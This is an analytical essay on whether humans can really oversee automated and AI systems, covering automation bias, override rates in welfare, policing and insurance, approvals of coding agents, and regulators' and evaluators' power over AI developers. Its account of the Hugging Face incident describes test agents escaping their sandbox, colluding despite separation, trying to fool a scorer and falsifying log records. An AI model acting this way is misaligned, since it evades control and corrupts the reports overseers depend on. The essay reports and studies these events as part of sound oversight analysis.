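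Making people answer for their decisions also helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were paid for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they became far more likely to override wrong advice, though the chatbot's errors still lowered their accuracy. Most employers would find it hard to do the same for reviewers, because they don't know which decisions were right until much later, if ever. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained of this lack of feedback.

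Training has had more limited success. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students taught about automation bias followed wrong advice less often, but still missed events that the machine failed to report. Adding a second person to the crew did not reduce either kind of error. In the American hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations.

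A warning about a specific case may help reviewers more than a general lesson. In one trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of which contained serious errors. Those who also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three other language models produced the ratings behind the lights, so this method works only while the models make different mistakes.

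### Experts with time and tools

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a good professional check. A doctor with a doubtful diagnosis can order another test or phone the patient, a programmer can run the code, and the officials in HMRC's pilot could consult payroll records. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only six facts about each applicant and no way to find out more. Many of the experiments therefore measure how well people judge an answer by its plausibility, without verifying it, and may underestimate how well experts do when they can verify.

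These experiments may also overestimate how well people catch errors at work. Participants know they are being studied and usually finish within an hour or two. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, which ought to have made people suspicious. A caseworker may see 200 correct recommendations before a wrong one, and by then she may be tired and have many files left to close.

A realistic trial would give experts their usual tools and caseload, with errors as rare as they are in practice. Measuring the share of errors that experts catch to within ten percentage points would take about 100 errors. If the machine were wrong 0.5% of the time, the experts would have to review about 20,000 outputs to encounter 100 errors, and someone else would have to establish the right answer for each output.

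## Do people refuse machine outputs when they can?

In most of those experiments, participants who noticed an error could simply pick another answer, but a caseworker may need her manager's permission to change a result. To refuse an output, staff need the authority to change the outcome, time to look into the case, another way of deciding it, and an employer who doesn't punish them for disagreeing with the software. According to the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), common assumptions about oversight include that operators have the authority to decide and a working means of overriding the system. The EU's AI Act requires something like both, but a law cannot easily ensure that staff have enough time or a manager who tolerates disagreement.

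### Override rates at work

From 2014, software at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, using 24 pieces of information such as age, disability and interview answers. The group determined what help people could apply for, and job centres had little to offer the roughly 30% in the group with the most serious difficulties. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they changed the software's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

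Many job centres were dissatisfied with the software despite the low rate of refusals. In an official evaluation, 44% called the sorting useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The rate may also have missed some refusals. Clerks had to match what people told them to fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different result could have chosen a different option and then accepted the computer's result.

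Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer enters the woman's answers to a questionnaire, and the resulting risk score determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they see more danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) concludes that officers were relying on the system's assessment instead of their own judgement.

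That may be true, but the 95% figure does not show it. Careful officers would also leave most scores alone if most scores were right. The figure is also old, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. Even full data would be hard to interpret, because if police give a woman an alarm button and nobody attacks her, either the score was too high or the protection worked. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025.

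The American health insurer Cigna had doctors approve its software's recommendations too quickly to have checked them. The software flagged claims in which a test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

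These doctors had medical training and the authority to approve a claim, so they were better placed to refuse than the Polish clerks. But Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and a doctor who opened each patient's file would have fallen far behind. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment and did not stop anyone from getting care, since the reviews took place after treatment. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a lawsuit over whether such a process counts as the individual review that California law requires.

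Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to prove one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

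### Deference or a good system?

An override rate combines the machine's mistakes with the reviewers' behaviour. If e is again the machine's error rate, and d and f are the shares of wrong and right outputs that reviewers change, the override rate is

ed + (1 − e)f

Suppose that software in a careful office is wrong in 1% of cases, and that staff correct 90% of the wrong results and mistakenly override 0.1% of the right ones. In a deferential office, the software is wrong in 20% of cases, and staff correct only 5% of the wrong results and override none of the right ones. Both offices override about 1% of results, but after 10,000 decisions the careful office is left with about 20 errors and the deferential one with 1,900.

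Planting known errors is the most direct way to tell the two offices apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends doing this. It also recommends checking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each case while approving as many as before, or spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. It concedes that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Staff could also inflate their review times by leaving files open without reading them.

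An organisation could also ask other staff to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer. If they agree with the machine much less often than colleagues who see its answer first, those colleagues are probably deferring to it. The organisation would still have to find out whose answers were right.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. They also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could judge a family's risk without relying on the score.

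### Robodebt and MIDAS

Australian officials used to check suspected benefit overpayments by hand, often by asking employers what they had paid. From 2015, the Robodebt scheme left more and more of this work to software and welfare recipients. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. The software would calculate that she had earned $500 every fortnight, even while she was on benefits, and she could end up with a debt unless she produced old payslips.

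Several people knew this was wrong. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, according to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors about false debts. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove that a claimant owed money. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on other people.

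Ministers and senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but they had promised large savings from it. Staff like Taylor understood the problem but had no power to stop the scheme. It ended only after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It had unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 381,000 people.

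Michigan accused people of unemployment fraud using software called MIDAS, which took a similar shortcut. It could spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden a job. The software sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. The agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MIDAS, leaving fewer people to look into doubtful cases.

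Employees reviewed some of the accusations but let many false ones through. Judges could cancel a finding against one claimant on appeal, but the agency went on using the software to accuse others. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, nearly two years after MIDAS began and about four months after claimants sued in federal court. In both Australia and Michigan, rulings for individual claimants did little to change the system until a case threatened the whole method.

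### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its MCAS flight software by flipping two switches between their seats. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

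Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know what they were fighting. Other warnings were going off, including some about conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. A US House committee's report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), shows that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

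The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before with a different crew. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the part of the tail that was moving, and the flight landed safely. He may have been better able to work out what was wrong because he was not also flying the aircraft.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots about the switches that stop MCAS, and the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight used them in March 2019. This was the correct way to refuse the system's output, but the switches also disabled the electric motor that the pilots needed to bring the nose back up. They could turn a wheel by hand instead, but at the aircraft's high speed this appears to have been too hard. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

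### Approving what an agent does

Users of AI agents have more time than those pilots, but an agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

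Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users are still watching and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in another 17% of cases users found Claude slow or excessive. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong file.

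Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure is as ambiguous as VioGén's 95%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no when a decision seems important to them. A quarter of sessions start with permission requests switched off.

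Anthropic also had an outside company plant a plainly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions. The command replaced the real one in a single request shown to a paid tester, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

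Adding the human testers to the classifier would hardly have helped. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them, so the two together would have stopped just under 90% of the dangerous commands. The testers did even worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people who must constantly approve actions stop paying attention, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which reduces the damage from a bad approval regardless of who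 or what gave it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that careless approvals could also make agents harder to oversee. If tired users approve any output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents trained on their approvals could learn to write that way, which would make the next user less careful. The paper does not show that this has happened in deployed agents.

An attentive person can still stop an agent. In July 2026 an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. The institute noted how much this had relied on human vigilance. A maintainer is well placed to refuse, because outside code normally stays out until a maintainer accepts it. He loses little by ignoring it, whereas a Claude Code user who refuses a request delays her own work.

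### Overrides that make things worse

People who have the authority and time to refuse a machine's output may do so badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

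*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that at 15 companies that tested job applicants, managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. The operators at Three Mile Island also made the accident worse by overriding a machine when they shut off the cooling pumps.

A high override rate can be as hard to interpret as a low one. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of a computer's warnings about prescriptions. Many of the warnings were unimportant, so doctors were often right to ignore them. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing unimportant warnings may well dismiss one about a dangerous dose too.

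### Refusing without a fallback

An institution can refuse all of a system's outputs by withdrawing it. Poland decided to scrap its system for sorting unemployed people after state auditors found that it was ineffective and could discriminate, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used. The job centres still had clerks who could interview people and decide what help to offer. Spain's National Police stopped using Veripol, a tool for detecting false crime reports from their wording, on 21 October 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). Officers could go back to judging the reports themselves. The ministry refused to release figures on how much they had used the tool, so outsiders cannot tell how much its removal changed.

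It is harder to stop using a machine's outputs once the people who did the work have gone. The designers who replaced the Sleipner platform's base could work without their computer program because they still knew the slide-rule methods. Cigna would have had more trouble reviewing claims without its system. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denied claims, the work would take 25,000 hours, which would occupy about 78 doctors full time for two months. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could do it in two and a half weeks. Alan Muney, the former executive who introduced the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

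Cigna had a cheaper fallback, which was to pay the claims. Before it added a nerve test to the software's list in 2014, it paid every claim for that test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, so going back to paying every claim would have cost it roughly $135 per denied claim.

Spanish police cannot do the equivalent because, as Eticas notes, they lack the resources to give every woman at risk a high level of protection. If they switched VioGén off, officers would have to decide for themselves which women to protect most closely, and they could be wrong too.

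## Can public bodies check and stop AI developers?

The Spanish police run VioGén, so they could at least switch it off. A government worried about a frontier AI model usually has to deal with the company that built it, and that company holds most of the evidence about whether the model is safe.

To check an AI developer, an outside body needs access to the model and the records of how the company built and tested it, people able to use that access, independence from the company, and the power to act on what it finds. Frances Kelsey had the equivalent of all four when she held up the approval of thalidomide in the United States. So far, no arrangement for overseeing AI developers clearly provides them all.

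### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to autonomous AI agents. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face at about the same time, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

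OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, the company asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI realised its own agents were the intruders (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier chances to stop. In May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had complete access and plenty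 of experts, so a lack of either cannot explain these decisions.

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model behind most of the attack, and they had to request data instead of searching for it themselves. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 of the records, and supplied the rest after they pointed out that the set was incomplete.

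METR and Redwood added a good deal to OpenAI's account. They found that the hundreds of agents that attacked another company already had a way to produce the test answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

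The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. According to the summary in the joint report, which Redwood Research also published, the researchers told the agents to solve each task in one intended way and warned that they would fail if they used another. The agents therefore knew they were breaking the rules.

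About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications were small, experimental and easy to spot, but they cast doubt on auditors' usual assumption that a system cannot rewrite the evidence about itself.

The agreement with OpenAI did not allow the investigators to examine how training had produced the behaviour, how good the safeguards had been, how OpenAI had handled the incident, or whether its planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that a full investigation should cover the causes in training and the developer's countermeasures, and accepted that this might take months. The public therefore knows about the decision of 27 June only from OpenAI, and nobody independent has asked the people involved why they let the test continue.

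OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators negotiated wording to show readers where it had done so, and stated that it had made no other cuts important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they admit they were aware while drafting that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their findings. Air crash investigators don't have this concern, because an airline cannot decline to be investigated.

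### What governments can demand

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information, and if these are not enough it can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

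The European Commission's spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility in public in connection with particular incidents.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests, some about safety, security and outside evaluation, and others to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. They were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks they were less simple than the title suggests. In the autumn the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents their agents had caused. A written answer is the company's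 own account, so the Commission can review it but would need to test the model or inspect original records to verify it.

The Hugging Face case also exposes a gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents were being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. It adds that the companies may fight this in court. Even if the Commission wins, it would have authority over an unreleased model only after the model had escaped. It could punish the developer for a poorly secured test environment but could not require an inspection beforehand.

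Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body whose researchers test frontier models, often before release, so it does not have to take a developer's word for what a model can do. But it gets access by agreement and cannot forbid a release. If it found something alarming, it could tell the company, ministers and the public.

No US federal agency has general power to approve or block AI models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028, by which time companies will probably have replaced every model now in use. In 2025, California legislators tried to build up the auditing profession with two bills. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to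 report their misconduct. All three measures rely on private auditors to inspect companies, and an auditor's bad report can't stop a developer unless an official has the power to act on it.

American officials have ordinary powers to investigate after something goes wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Prosecutors can subpoena records on the matters that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation, although they may need help understanding the records.

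### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that AI companies give "embedded evaluators", an outside team, continuing access much like an employee's. This was his first step toward improving models more slowly, which Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* developers should do so that work on the risks can keep up. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

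Evaluators work inside the company because outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, when much of the danger may have passed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such a test also could not show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the timeline of the break-in supports it.

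At the end of September, the leading American developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though a company that broke its pledge might be embarrassed.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Some evidence suggests that this can change what a company claims. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, using nonpublic material, it expected Anthropic to revise the published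 version.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to test, among other things, the company's claim that training did not reward models for working against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The terms are more restrictive than Altman's pledge suggested. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

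Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not give assessors the same access as employees. He seems to be right, because OpenAI gives each assessor what a particular assessment needs, whereas an employee may come across a problem that nobody had thought to assess.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they may see | Who can refuse a release |
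|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Documents and information it demands, and the model if it opens an evaluation | The Commission, as well as the company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | What the company agrees to share | The company |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | What the company and the auditor agree | The company |
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Employee-like access, in METR's case | Anthropic |
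| OpenAI's assessors | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI |

### Who has said no

Developers themselves have made most of the decisions to pause training or hold back models. Besides its training pauses in August and September 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. These decisions were expensive and slowed the companies down in a very competitive industry, which suggests that a company will sometimes stop without being forced to.

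These cases do not show that companies stop often enough. A count of pauses, like an override rate, means little unless we know how often there was good reason to pause. Outsiders learned about the decision of 27 June because the tests ended in a break-in at another company. Outsiders have no list of similar decisions that caused no harm, or of models that a company released despite staff doubts.

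A developer that checks itself can also change the standard. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so the promise now lapses when it would matter most. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and proposed principles for legislation.

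According to The Decoder, he had already called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Such an agency would have the authority to act, but it would still need people who could tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

### Can private evaluators fill the gap?

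Public bodies employ some of the experts needed to check AI developers. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists. The institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service, but Anthropic was offering many researchers more than $300,000, excluding shares. Regulators may therefore train good evaluators and soon lose them to the companies those evaluators used to inspect.

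Testing methods are also becoming less able to measure the strongest models. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached. An agency using such a test could tell that a new model was very capable, but not how much more capable it was than the last one.

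Private evaluators have experience that governments could use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. No law required this. Governments already rely on private firms to audit company accounts, and could set the standards for AI evaluators, check their work and keep the final decision.

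Accounting also shows the danger of evaluators having other business with the companies they assess. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

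METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a developer for access. It can't do its job without that access, and a company with several evaluators to choose from can favor the more agreeable ones. The public evaluation institutions that Park proposes would be less exposed to this pressure if the law guaranteed their access.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them things that appear in no document. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two said that former colleagues were now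 afraid to speak to outsiders, and evaluators will miss information if employees are afraid to talk to them.

Small teams are another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Six people can still do useful work if they choose one claim and test it thoroughly, as Apollo Research plans to do. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

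The investigation at OpenAI needed computing power and a strong model as well as staff. Many of the 1,300 records ran to millions of words or fragments of words, far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI gave them free, and OpenAI had to raise the limit on how fast they could use its model tenfold. A public body would have needed a budget for the computing and either the company's cooperation or a strong enough model of its own.

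The investigators used most of that computing to run AI agents, which read the records for them and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents in the records, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

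## Does the ability to check survive reliance on machines?

The investigators who had AI agents read OpenAI's records still had to judge what those agents reported. People usually learn to make such judgements by doing the work themselves, and AI now does much of that work. Bainbridge saw the same problem in plant operators. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Checking a piece of work takes nearly as much skill as doing it.
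2. People acquire and keep that skill by doing the work.
3. When a machine does the work, people stop doing it.
4. So people who rely on a machine gradually lose the ability to check it.

If this is right, human oversight could work well for twenty years, while the people who learned their trade before AI are still employed, and then fail when they retire.

### When checking takes the skill of doing

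Checking does not always take that much skill. Anyone who can multiply can check Cole's factors. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, calls such checks "bounded" because a person can make them quickly without redoing the work, for example by putting a claimed solution back into its equation. An "unbounded" check has no such shortcut.

Osano illustrates an unbounded check with a lake where people want to know how many fish they can catch each year. In a common model, a stock of P tonnes grows by rP(1 − P/K) tonnes a year, where r is the growth rate and K is the largest stock the lake can support. The stock grows fastest when P is half of K, so the largest catch that growth can replace is rK/4. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, that is 1,000 tonnes a year.

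An AI system that recommends catching 1,000 tonnes of fish a year has done the arithmetic correctly but leaves no margin for a fall in the stock. If a hard winter cuts the stock from 5,000 tonnes to 4,000, it grows by only 960 tonnes a year. If people still catch 1,000, the stock keeps shrinking until no fish are left. Someone who has worked through the model would know this, but someone who could only check the arithmetic would approve the catch.

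Osano argues that AI is most useful for tasks without a bounded check, such as modelling and research-level argument, so people hand over the work they are least able to check. This is often true, but programmers also hand over a lot of work that tests can partly check, and Lean can check proofs that very few people could follow. Koberda (2026) notes in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that almost anyone can ask an AI system for a sophisticated proof, but finding a subtle mistake in it may take years of training.

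The claim that people learn to check work by doing it themselves is less certain. Osano admits that nobody has shown whether students must do mathematics by hand before they can judge it, or whether schools have always taught it that way.

Reliance on machines could reduce the number of people able to check their outputs. Experts may lose their skills, beginners may never learn them, and employers and universities may take on fewer beginners.

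### Experts who stop practising

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera can now use software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It looked only at examinations done without the software.

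*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% of 648 examinations. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations instead of 145. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

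A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the drop, because the patients, the season or something else at the hospitals may also have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the software, they chose at random which examinations would use it, so the doctors were not saving it for their harder patients.

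The drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for much longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, compared 13 doctors' results before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The trial covered 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025, and measured how often doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across:

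| Doctors | Before | With the software | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial does not rule out a modest loss among the experienced doctors, whose odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24%. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The evidence is weaker for the seven less experienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

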